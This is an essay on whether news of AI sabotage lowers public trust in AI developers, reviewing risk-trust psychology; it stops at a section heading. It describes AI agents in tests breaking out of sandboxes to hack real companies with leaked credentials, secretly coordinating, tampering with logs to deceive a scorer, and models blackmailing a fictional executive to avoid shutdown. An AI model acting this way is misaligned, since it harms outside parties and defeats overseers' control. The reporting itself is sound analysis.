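# How News of AI Sabotage Affects Public Trust in AI Developers

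## What a sabotage revelation is, and what trust means here

In July 2026 a group of AI models broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models belonged to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which was testing how well they could attack software. OpenAI had not told them to attack Hugging Face, and did not know for about a week that they had. The public learned the story over six weeks, first from Hugging Face, then from OpenAI, and then from outside investigators.

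News of AI sabotage matters for trust because very few people can inspect an AI system or the company that builds it, so everyone else has to rely on what they hear. Since 1993, psychologists who study risk have argued about whether one bad event reduces trust in an institution more than many good events increase it. Applying that argument to AI developers requires some care with terms, since people use "AI sabotage" to mean several different things and "trust" to mean even more.

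### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. It ran the test with its usual safeguards off and inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. Thousands of copies of the models worked as agents, planning and carrying out long series of actions without a person directing each step. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

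Some of the tasks may have no solution. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for each other, then a way onto the internet, and then login credentials that other people had exposed online. They used these credentials to get into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, conducted an outside investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

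Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion, that it did not know which model the system used, and that it had gone to the police. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to investigate their own test systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of those credentials because the intruder had used them.

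OpenAI (2026) published its admission on 21 July and described the event as "an unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the same day that his company saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face published a detailed technical account in late July, and two OpenAI employees gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. On 26 August OpenAI released its technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which used the phrase "warning shot". METR published its findings the same day.

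Accounts of the dates differ, mostly because they count from different events. Fortune (2026) and a timeline by the magazine's AI reporter, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, put the agents inside Hugging Face's servers on 9 July. OpenAI's own chronology has the agents reaching the internet on 8 July and compromising Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The Wall Street Journal also used 11 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, and the "ten days" in that headline start from that date. Sources give three dates for the first contact between the companies. The programmer Simon Willison, working from the Black Hat talk, gave 16 July (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*); OpenAI gives 17 July; and Security Affairs, relaying Reuters,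 has the two companies first discussing the breach on or around 20 July. The last two are compatible, since OpenAI made its 17 July inquiry as a worried customer. Forlini's first article dates Hugging Face's technical account to 27 July, and a later one dates it to 29 July.

OpenAI's chronology is the most detailed of these and the natural one to follow. But OpenAI has a stake in how the events are described, and checking the chronology was not part of METR's assignment.

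### Three kinds of news

The Hugging Face story mixes three things that readers should keep separate. A test finding is what a model does in a scenario that researchers built to provoke it. A real incident is harm to people or systems outside the developer's test. The third is what the developer did or failed to do.

The best-known test finding comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2025 its researchers had several AI models each handle the email of an invented company. Each model could learn from the messages that an executive meant to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports how often each model threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown: 96% of the time for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

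The executive was fictional, and the researchers had deliberately left the model few gentler ways to keep itself running, so these startling rates don't estimate how often ordinary users would encounter blackmail. In a variant where Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the scenario was real, it resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it judged the scenario real and under 7% of those where it judged it a test. A model's statements about what it thinks is real are shaky evidence, as Anthropic found a year later, so this difference only weakly suggests that tests understate the danger.

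Real incidents have victims. OpenAI's is the largest on record, and it prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases on 30 July. On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth that the first search had missed, and said that a wider search of some 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as bad. In every case, the model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error in exercises built by an outside partner gave it access.

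- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data.
- An internal research model scanned around 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it had worked out that the target was real.
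- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026, after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic separates these four from another case. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on 4 August, in a test that deliberately gave the model internet access.

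All of these real incidents began as tests. They don't belong in the first category because an outside party was harmed, or at least hacked. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations affected in its first three cases, and neither had noticed anything.

News about a developer's conduct can emerge without any new misbehaviour by a model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), published on 26 August, mostly added details about what people at OpenAI knew and did. In late May an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the affected system offline after an outage in early July, then resumed testing on 7 July, a day before agents got back onto the internet. The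 company conceded that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. By then Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

The same event can be more than one kind of news, and people disagree about which kind it is. Tom's Hardware cites the security specialist Jake Williams, who saw the Hugging Face break-in as a failure of control because a model that could do all this was never properly contained. On that view, the July disclosure was news about OpenAI more than about its models.

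### Whether it was sabotage

Sabotage, in the strict sense, means understanding what the people in charge want and deliberately working against it. AI developers already write reports on this danger. In one, Anthropic argued that two of its 2025 models posed no significant risk of "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes" (quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

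By Anthropic's own account, its four incidents were not sabotage in the strict sense. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that the models were reckless, pushing on with the task even when this could do harm, and that they tended to read the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to conceal anything.

The evidence on Mythos 5 is the most worrying. During the run, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, then restarted the model from points partway through. The model became more willing to mention possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the scenario, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time,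 compared with roughly 30% for two newer Claude models.

This was a change from July, when Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend). In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. A company judging its own models has an obvious interest in calling them "reckless" rather than "treacherous", so the judgement will be more credible if METR, which has an agreement to investigate all four cases, reaches the same view.

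OpenAI's incident is harder to classify. According to METR, the agents could already produce the answers to their tasks and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to deceive the automated scorer, an effort that included tampering with records of their own actions. That is deception, though OpenAI saw little sign that the agents had tried to mislead human reviewers.

The difference between recklessness and sabotage matters little to the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered, but it matters a good deal for predicting what a model will do next. If a model is reckless, closing the open connection removes most of the danger, whereas a saboteur looks for another way out. OpenAI's agents did look for another way after staff rebuilt the system that carried the first message board, and they set up a new board by other means.

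Few people will distinguish cases this finely, and a study of public trust has to start from what the public hears. "Sabotage revelation" is therefore best defined broadly, as public news that an AI system acted harmfully against the intentions of its developer or user, in a test or in the real world. This includes reckless actions as well as deliberate betrayal.

### Trust, and in whom

In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, the psychologists Eiser and White (2006) distinguish between baseline and marginal trust. Baseline trust is how much people trust someone in general, before a given piece of news. Marginal trust is the change that the news produces. In their example, your general confidence in weather forecasts is the baseline. If a forecaster predicted a dry day yesterday and you got soaked, you believe the forecaster a little less today, and that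 drop is marginal trust. A survey that finds low trust in AI companies measures the baseline, but it cannot by itself show that any particular incident lowered it.

Trustworthiness is how far someone deserves trust, whatever people think, so it differs from both of these. OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate in June 2026, when hardly anyone outside the company had reason to suspect it. By late August the public knew, but OpenAI had also shut down the research model chiefly responsible and tightened its controls. The company quite possibly became more trustworthy in the same weeks that it gave people reasons to trust it less.

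Eiser and White drew a triangle linking an ordinary person, a hazard and the experts who assess and report on it. The person can't assess the hazard alone, so they decide how far to believe the experts. This is trust in a role and in the system of expertise behind it, which differs from trust in a friend. The scheme fits a weather forecast because forecasters don't cause the weather. But OpenAI made the models, tested them and told the public what had happened, so it was both the source of the hazard and the expert reporting on it.

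A person can trust a model, its developer and those who oversee both to different degrees. Someone might expect a chatbot to answer honestly but doubt that its maker would admit a security failure, or think the models dangerous but the company candid about the danger. Overseers include regulators, government testers and private evaluators such as METR, and confidence in them depends partly on the terms under which they work. For example, METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

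Researchers have proposed many reasons why people trust others to manage a risk. Eiser and White reduce them to the beliefs that those in charge are competent, care about the public's safety, and are honest. In their two postal surveys, about mobile phones and the redevelopment of old industrial land, scientists and doctors scored high and businesses scored low. AI developers are businesses that employ many scientists, and it isn't obvious whether people are thinking of the business or the scientists when a pollster asks about them.

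One piece of news can strengthen some of these grounds for trust and weaken others. OpenAI's admission of 21 July hurt its reputation for competence and arguably helped its reputation for honesty. Anthropic's September correction is harder to interpret, because a sympathetic reader sees a company willing to withdraw a flattering explanation, while a hostile one notices that the company gave that explanation in the first place. Surveys show that people who trust an institution tend to rate it competent and honest, but Eiser and White warn that some of them may give those ratings because they already trusted it.

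## The claim that trust is easier to destroy than to create

The best-known claim about marginal trust is the asymmetry principle, that trust is easier to destroy than to create. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic wrote that trust usually grows slowly but "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". He attributed the bitterness that had developed in disputes over technological risks to distrust, and rejected the idea that the public was simply ignorant or irrational.

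Slovic's evidence supports a milder version of his claim about trust. If the full claim is right, a company can't expect several years of safe operation to protect its reputation from one bad week.

### The power plant study

Slovic and three colleagues gave 103 students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant. Some items suggested that the plant was well run, such as one saying it kept good records of its operations and fuel shipments, while others reported problems such as poor record keeping. For each item, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers and rated the size of the change on a scale up to 7.

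Half of the students (50.0%) rated the loss of trust at 6 or 7 when the health of people living nearby was worse than average, but only 18.3% rated the gain that high when it was better than average. The most effective good news was that a board of local citizens had the power to close the plant, and only 38.4% rated the resulting gain in trust at 6 or 7.

Slovic published only the share of students who gave these extreme answers. When Eiser and White reanalysed the data using every answer, the bad items had an average effect of -4.73 and the good items +3.07, on a scale from -7 to +7. The asymmetry is real but looks smaller by this measure, with bad news having about one and a half times the effect of good news on average. The extreme answers to the health items differ by a factor of almost three.

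If we roughly assume that these effects add up, two average pieces of good news would more than repair the damage from one average piece of bad news. Bad news would still have the larger effect, but the difference is much smaller than the phrase "in an instant" implies.

Individual items also varied widely around the averages. Students hardly minded if the plant gave nothing to local charities, and a serious accident that staff brought under control was among the less damaging items. Falsified records, employees drunk on the job, the lack of an adequate emergency plan and a cover-up were among the most damaging. Some good news raised trust more than some bad news lowered it.

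### Slovic's four reasons

Slovic argued that bad events are easier to see than good ones. An accident or a lie is a definite event, whereas good performance is mostly the absence of events, and he asked how many positive events one day of safe operation should count as. The same is true of AI. Anthropic's first search of its test runs found three incidents that can each be described in a sentence, but the uneventful runs leave little to write about.

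The press may widen this gap by giving bad news more coverage. On 20 March 1991, the medical journal *JAMA* printed two studies of radiation and cancer back to back, one that found an effect and one that found none. Koren and Klein (1991) searched 168 North American daily newspapers from the following week and found 19 reports in 17 newspapers. Nine reports covered only the study that found an effect, ten covered both, and none covered only the reassuring study. Reports that covered both gave the worrying study an average of 354 words and the reassuring one 192.

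This is one pair of studies, and roughly nine in ten of the newspapers ignored both. It's also unclear whether the journalists preferred bad news or just preferred studies that found an effect to studies that found none. A larger comparison of medical research, *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (2017), points towards the second explanation. Newspapers covered 53 initial studies, all of which had found a statistically significant effect, and none of the 174 that hadn't. The distinction makes little practical difference to a developer, because good news about safety is usually news that nothing happened.

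Nearly everyone's impression of an AI developer is secondhand, and secondhand accounts also seem to skew negative. *When the Dirt Sticks* (Ames, 2005) reports three studies in which people disproportionately passed on the negative parts of their impressions. Those who heard about a person secondhand thought worse of them than those with firsthand impressions did, even when the firsthand impression was good.

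Slovic's next reason was that bad events carry more weight once people know about them. His own study supports this, as does earlier work on how people judge character. In 1986 the psychologists Rothbart and Park asked panels of 10 or 11 people per question about 150 personality traits. One question was how many instances of behaviour it would take to show that someone did not have the trait after all. *The confirmability and disconfirmability of trait concepts revisited* (Tausch, Kenworthy and Hewstone, 2007) summarises the result, which was that good traits were hard to confirm and easy to disconfirm, and bad traits the reverse. The panel wanted far more evidence to stop believing someone was cruel than to stop believing someone was polite.

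Trust is probably easier to destroy than to create because bad behaviour is rare. *Perceived changes in trait attributions to others and the self* (Sanbonmatsu, Adams and White, 2022) argues that honesty is so common that people expect an honest person to be honest every time, so a few lies are enough to overturn the impression. A true statement from a suspected liar proves little, because liars tell the truth too. Students surveyed for the paper reported that their good impressions of other people's traits had changed more often than their bad ones. The correlation was modest, at 0.25, and differences in how common the relevant behaviour is could statistically account for it. If that is the reason, bad behaviour matters mainly because it is unusual, and people would learn less about any one AI developer from a break-in if every developer had them.

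Trust in someone's competence does not seem to be much easier to destroy than to create. Tausch and colleagues found a strong asymmetry for traits related to warmth, but a weak one or none for traits related to competence. Other psychologists have found the asymmetry reversed for intelligence. One brilliant act outweighs several stupid ones, because only a clever person can do something brilliant, while anyone can do something stupid.

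This matters for AI because competence is one reason to trust a developer. The research on intelligence might suggest that a technical failure damages trust in a company less than a lie would, but I doubt that this applies to a failure to contain a dangerous model.

 Containment resembles honesty more than brilliance: a developer has to succeed every time, and one escape is enough to show that it didn't.

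Slovic's third reason was that people find bad news more believable than good news. The psychologists Siegrist and Cvetkovich tested this in 2001 by giving people invented information about a food colouring. Eiser and White report that, on average, people were more inclined to trust a message that the colouring was harmful than one that it was safe. The experiment measured trust in a message about a substance, which differs from trust in the people who manage a risk.

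The source of news about AI developers probably matters too. OpenAI's admission that its agents had broken into Hugging Face was easy to believe because the company had no obvious reason to invent it. Anthropic's statement that its wider search had found nothing else as bad as its four incidents may also be true, but it serves the company's interests and outsiders can't easily check it.

Finally, Slovic argued that distrust reinforces itself. People who distrust someone tend to avoid them, and so miss experiences that might have changed their minds. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, showed how this can make bad impressions outlast good ones. Suppose two people try the same chatbot, and by luck one gets an unusually good answer and the other an unusually poor one. The first comes back, and later answers correct their overly good impression. The second leaves and never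 learns that the poor answer was a fluke. This can happen even if both people give good and bad experiences equal weight.

People are more likely to revise a bad impression of something they have to deal with often, such as a chatbot required at work. But using a chatbot reveals almost nothing about how its developer runs security tests, so even daily users depend on the news for that information.

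Slovic also thought that existing trust or distrust would "color our interpretation of events". This is plausible, but it works in both directions. Someone who admires a company will explain away its failures, just as a critic will explain away its successes. This effect helps explain why attitudes last, but does not by itself explain why trust should fall faster than it rises.

### Negativity bias

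Slovic's claim is a special case of negativity bias, the tendency for bad things to affect people more than equivalent good things. Two large reviews of the evidence appeared in 2001.

*Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister et al., 2001) reviewed research on emotions, relationships, learning and much else, and found that bad events generally affect people more than good ones. In one study of job interviews, it took 3.8 unfavourable pieces of information on average to turn a decision to hire into a rejection, but 8.8 favourable ones to turn a rejection into a decision to hire. In a study of everyday life, a bad day lowered people's well-being the next day, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. The review suggests that this pattern evolved because an animal that misses an opportunity can usually try again, but one that ignores a danger may die.

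The reviewers argued that bad events outweigh good ones when the amounts of each are equal, but that many good events can outweigh a single bad one. The idea was too broad for a systematic literature search, so they started from about 100 replies to an email they had sent to other psychologists, which may have brought in more examples than counterexamples. In the British Psychological Society's *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, one of the reviewers later said that they had looked hard for genuine exceptions, with all else equal, and had found none. The results on intelligence look like an exception. One could reply that clever and stupid acts aren't equally informative, but the same is true of honest and dishonest acts.

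Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001), were readier to admit exceptions. They thought that memory favours good events on balance, and in their own unpublished data, simple gains and losses of money didn't reliably show the bias. They also separated several effects that the phrase "bad is stronger" runs together, and two of these matter for trust:

- *Negative potency* means that a bad event has more effect than a good event of the same size, when people consider each separately.
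- *Negativity dominance* means that a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. A cockroach ruins a good meal, but no delicacy can rescue a plate of cockroaches.

Negativity dominance can be extreme in moral judgements. Rozin and Royzman describe a survey in which a few hundred psychology students said how many lives a murderer would have to save, each time risking their own life, to be forgiven for one murder. The median answer was 25.

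### What the students' answers cannot show

Slovic's study did not test his claim that a single mistake wipes out trust that took years to build. That claim is about dominance, or how good and bad events combine in an overall judgment. His students rated each event separately, which tests potency, or how strongly each event affects trust on its own. They never judged a plant with ten good years and one cover-up, so the study doesn't show how much a good record would have protected it. People judging an AI developer have to weigh this kind of mixed record.

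Even as a test of potency, the study has a problem, because it's hard to match good and bad events by size. Financial gains and losses can be compared in money, but news about a power plant has no common scale. The health items aren't equivalent, because a badly run plant can make its neighbours ill, but a well-run plant can't make them healthier than average. Good health nearby is therefore weak evidence of good management, and students who gave it a low rating may have recognised this.

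The students were also predicting their reactions to hypothetical events. Nobody measured their trust before and after real news, or checked whether a loss of trust lasted. People can be wrong about how they would react. It is also a common belief that trust is fragile, and Eiser and White cite the saying that trust comes on foot but leaves on horseback. Some students may have been reporting that belief instead of predicting their own reactions.

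Long-term trends in trust also count against the strongest form of the claim. Eiser and White point out that if people abandoned an institution after one failure, trust would soon disappear. Trust in public institutions fell steeply between the 1950s and the 1970s, but it then levelled off, and for some institutions it rose.

The choice of industry also matters, because many people already disliked nuclear power and bad news about it confirmed what they believed. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found the same asymmetry among 396 people in Britain, but they asked about genetically modified food, which also had many opponents. The asymmetry alone does not show whether people responded to the news because it was bad or because it fit their existing opinion, so Poortinga and Pidgeon also examined the role of prior beliefs.

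## When the asymmetry shrinks or reverses

Poortinga and Pidgeon found that people with clear views on genetically modified food, whether for or against, interpreted events in line with those views. People without clear views still gave bad news more weight than good.

Confirmatory bias is the tendency to accept news that fits one's beliefs and discount news that doesn't. Like negativity bias, it should make bad news affect trust more than good news when people dislike an industry. When people like the industry, though, good news should have the larger effect.

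### Prior attitudes

Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, ran two surveys, one about the nuclear power industry and one about the food supply. People who distrusted the industry reported less trust than others after both bad and good news. That alone proves little, since they trusted it less to begin with. Better evidence comes from the nuclear survey, in which distrustful people saw both good and bad news as less favourable than trusting people did, and found bad news more informative than good. According to Eiser and White, good news about the plant's managers raised trust among people who already trusted them. If this holds generally, good news raises trust in a distrusted company least among the people it most needs to persuade.

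In Siegrist and Cvetkovich's food colouring experiment, the worrying message reported a definite effect and the reassuring one reported no effect, so people may have trusted the worrying message more because its finding was definite. *Trust in Risky Messages* (White, Pahl and colleagues, 2003) re-examined the experiment in a study of food additives with 235 people, separating whether a message was worrying from whether its finding was definite. People still trusted worrying messages more, but only those who already had a negative attitude distrusted the reassuring ones.

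They then asked 252 people about a vitamin, an additive with a better reputation. People had more confidence in messages that fitted their existing attitude, and good news changed their view of the risk more than bad news did. Negativity bias alone can't explain these results. But like the original experiment, these studies measured trust in messages, not in companies.

*Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) is more relevant to trust in companies. White and Eiser wrote six good and six bad news items about either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad news again had the larger effect on trust when the items were about nuclear power, but good news had the larger effect when they were about pharmaceuticals.

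This is the best-known evidence that the asymmetry can reverse, but it has two weaknesses. The sample was small (the published statistics imply that about 36 people judged the nuclear items). The reversal is also narrow, because it came from news about company policies. Eiser and White report that bad single events still outweighed good ones, even for pharmaceuticals. An AI system breaking into another company's servers is a single event, so this exception matters more for AI developers than the overall reversal does.

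It's also unclear why the two industries differed. In their 2006 paper, Eiser and White attribute the result to confirmatory bias. In the original article, they described pharmaceuticals as the less hazardous industry and favoured an explanation based on how much each piece of news reveals about the managers. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nuclear power is both more disliked and more capable of causing a disaster. If attitudes drive the asymmetry, an AI developer with a popular chatbot has some protection. If perceived hazard drives it, that protection should weaken as people come to think of the models as dangerous, even if they like using them.

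Attitudes to a technology may also shape trust in whoever speaks about it. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) reports that people's attitudes to the food seemed to shape their trust in information sources, and that this trust did not seem to affect how they reacted to the information. By analogy, someone who resents AI for reasons unrelated to safety may be less inclined to believe a developer's account of an incident.

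### Single events and policies

The breadth of the news also limits the asymmetry. News can describe a single event, such as "An accident occurs at a plant in another state", or a policy that affects what happens on many occasions, such as "There is careful selection and training of employees". Slovic's original list mixed the two, so White and Eiser sorted his 45 items into events and policies and reanalysed the students' answers. They then repeated the comparison with their own items, written to make the distinction clearer.

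The table gives the average size of the change in trust in a nuclear plant's managers, ignoring direction. Slovic's scale ran up to 7 and the newer study's up to 3, so only the ratios in the last column are comparable between the two studies.

| Items | Good news | Bad news | Bad divided by good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's, single events | 2.50 | 5.10 | 2.0 |
| Slovic's, policies | 3.64 | 4.35 | 1.2 |
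| New items, single events | 0.83 | 1.55 | 1.9 |
| New items, policies | 1.69 | 1.68 | 1.0 |

In both studies, a bad event affected trust about twice as much as a good one. For policies, the difference was small with Slovic's items and absent with the new items. Even in an industry that many people disliked, a good policy could raise trust as much as a bad policy lowered it.

White and Eiser had expected policies to have more effect than events whether the news was good or bad, reasoning that a policy reveals more about an organisation. Policies did have more effect when the news was good. When it was bad, they had only slightly more effect than events with the new items, and less with Slovic's. Eiser and White explain this with Slovic's point that bad events are easier to see than good ones. Policies are somewhat vague whether they are good or bad, so bad policies would not be easier to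 see than good ones.

Another explanation is that one good act is weak evidence of good management, because badly run plants also do some things right. A rule that staff must report every fault is stronger evidence, if the plant enforces it. A single serious failure can already reveal a lot about how the managers work, so learning that they also have a bad policy adds less.

Enforcement matters because participants in these experiments learned about a policy as a fact, whereas the public usually learns about one from the company that adopted it. A policy that binds the company, or that outsiders can check, should therefore increase trust more than a promise would. Poortinga and Pidgeon found something similar when they studied what people considered important for maintaining trust in the regulation of genetically modified crops. The main conditions were labelling, public consultation, making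 companies liable for damage, and a test that could detect modified produce. Labelling and testing help people check what they are eating, and liability makes companies pay for their mistakes.

An AI developer's announcement that a search of past test runs found no further break-ins is the weak kind of good news. Anthropic's agreement to let METR investigate its four incidents is probably better, though it covers only past incidents. Giving an outside evaluator a standing right to investigate every future incident would fully qualify as a policy.

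### Reading about a betrayal and experiencing one

All of these studies asked people to react to written news. *Vulnerability or resilience?* (Zhu, Yao and Jiang, 2023) instead had 138 Chinese students play a game with an anonymous partner, who was actually simulated by a computer. A student could take a safe option that paid both players 10 yuan, or a risky one that paid either 15 yuan each or 8 to the student and 22 to the partner. Some students believed the partner chose the outcome of the risky option, and others believed a lottery decided it. After seeing the outcome, they played again.

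Being cheated by the partner lowered students' willingness to take the risk more than being treated fairly raised it. Bad luck in a lottery did not have this outsized effect. When another 148 students received the information as a description, good and bad news about the partner had effects of similar size.

Slovic's students reacted unevenly to good and bad news even though they were only reading it, so people who only read about an AI incident may not react evenly either. The result of the game is also fragile. It only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the students in the game started at about 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 9, which left them more room to fall than to rise.

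### Surveys before and after real accidents

Surveys taken both before and after a real accident avoid the problem of hypothetical news, but most of them measure attitudes to nuclear power, and few measure trust in the people who run it. Eiser and White describe one by Eiser, Spears and Webley, who sent out a questionnaire about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition grew, both to an existing plant about 16 kilometres away and to building new ones, but the shift was modest, and people's earlier attitudes strongly predicted their later ones. National polls from the same spring recorded a larger swing against new power stations.

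*Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) reports that people's attitudes after Chernobyl were closely related to whether they blamed that particular reactor and how its staff ran it, or nuclear technology in general. Someone who already supports nuclear power has a reason to prefer the narrower explanation.

The accident at Fukushima in March 2011 allowed a better test. In *Acceptance of nuclear power*, Siegrist and Visschers (2013) surveyed the same 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2010, immediately after the accident, and in October 2011. Acceptance of nuclear power fell, but the average change was moderate, and the correlations between the surveys were high.

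These correlations show only that the people most in favour of nuclear power before the accident were mostly still the most in favour afterwards. If everyone had become less favourable by exactly the same amount, however large, the correlation would have been perfect. The evidence that Fukushima did limited damage is therefore the moderate average change. The correlations also do not show that confirmatory bias was at work, since that would require opponents and supporters to have reacted differently to the same accident.

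Another Swiss panel suggests that people turned against nuclear power mainly because they saw fewer benefits in it. Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014), in *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, interviewed 561 people about 15 months before the accident and 20 months after it. Respondents saw somewhat more risk after the accident, but this did not explain why some supporters became opponents. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, connect the drop in perceived benefits to promises after the accident that cleaner energy could replace nuclear power easily and cheaply. People who depend on AI at work have no such replacement, so they may keep accepting the technology after an incident that lowers their trust in its developers.

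Laboratory work on AI has found a similar gap between use and trust. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI system that made errors for a period. Once the errors stopped, their joint performance returned to its earlier level, and people said they relied on the system as much as before, but their reported trust did not recover. If customers stay after an incident, the developer can't infer that they still trust it.

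Fukushima had very different effects in Britain and Japan. Poortinga and colleagues compared national surveys and found that about a third of British people had a favourable view of nuclear power in 2005, in 2010 and five months after the accident. In Japan, where trust was already low, the share who thought that current rules were sufficient to control nuclear power fell by about half, from 19% in early 2007 to 9% in July 2011. The surveys were far apart and interviewed different people each time, so other events may have contributed to the fall, including a leak at another Japanese plant later in 2007.

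Distance is the obvious explanation for the difference, but media coverage may also have contributed. British and French coverage focused on the tsunami as a natural disaster, while Bearth and Siegrist note that German and Swiss journalists emphasised what the accident meant for their own reactors. The effect of this coverage is hard to separate from that of the national attitudes that helped produce it.

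Trust can also recover faster than Slovic's principle suggests. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) used European surveys to track British confidence in the companies, universities and government bodies responsible for biotechnology. Confidence fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, during a series of alarming stories about genetically modified potatoes harming rats and modified maize harming butterflies. By 2002 it had risen to 50%, even though it had emerged in 2000 that farmers had unknowingly planted unapproved modified seed.

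This recovery was easier than one after a real disaster, because no harm to anyone's health had been confirmed and the worst of the coverage had passed by 2002. Three years after Fukushima, Chen, Zhou and colleagues returned to an area of China for *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* and found that trust and acceptance had recovered to different degrees. But people were more opposed to a nuclear plant in their own city than before the accident, and much less willing to tolerate incidents. A survey of general acceptance alone would have missed this.

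### What to expect for AI developers

Neither explanation is enough by itself. Negativity bias can't explain the vitamin study, and confirmatory bias can't explain the results for undecided people in Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey, who had no strong opinion to confirm. Confirmatory bias also doesn't easily explain why bad events outweighed good ones in the better-liked pharmaceutical industry. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, found some support for the asymmetry outside disputes over technology, among 393 student nurses judging how risks were managed at work. Both biases probably operate, with prior attitudes determining how visible the negativity bias is.

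AI developers already had little public trust. Negativity bias predicts that a sabotage revelation will lower it among all kinds of people, and that good news of similar size won't restore it. Confirmatory bias also predicts a fall on average, since most people are inclined to believe bad news about developers, but it predicts that the fall will be uneven. People who distrust OpenAI would treat the Hugging Face break-in as proof that they were right, while its admirers would excuse it, so the gap in trust between the two groups would widen.

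Research on machines suggests nearly the opposite. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* offers a possible reason why people lose trust quickly and gain it slowly. People who trust a machine's advice expect it to be close to the truth every time, so one large error contradicts that expectation. People who distrust it expect erratic advice, which is sometimes right, so an accurate answer doesn't change their minds. If the same is true of developers, their admirers have the most trust to lose, critics will hardly react, and the two groups will move closer together.

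A survey that questioned the same people before and after a revelation could test these predictions, but it would need to account for two effects that make it look as if admirers had lost the most trust. Critics who already give a company the lowest possible score can't give it a lower one, however angry they are, so they would look unmoved (a floor effect). And some people who give a very high score in one survey do so partly by chance, so they will tend to give a lower one next time even if nothing has happened.

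For now, the asymmetry probably matters most among undecided people. Many people have heard of ChatGPT without forming a firm opinion of how OpenAI manages risk, and Poortinga and Pidgeon's results suggest that bad news affects them more than good news does. A break-in is also a single event, the kind of news for which the asymmetry has been most consistent. But the Chernobyl and Swiss panels suggest that trust will fall moderately on average when the harm happens to someone else. Hugging Face's servers are a distant concern for most people, much as Fukushima was for the British. The Japanese figures are a better guide to an incident that harms the public directly, and they show that trust can fall a long way even when it is already low.

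## Whether a strong reaction to one event is reasonable

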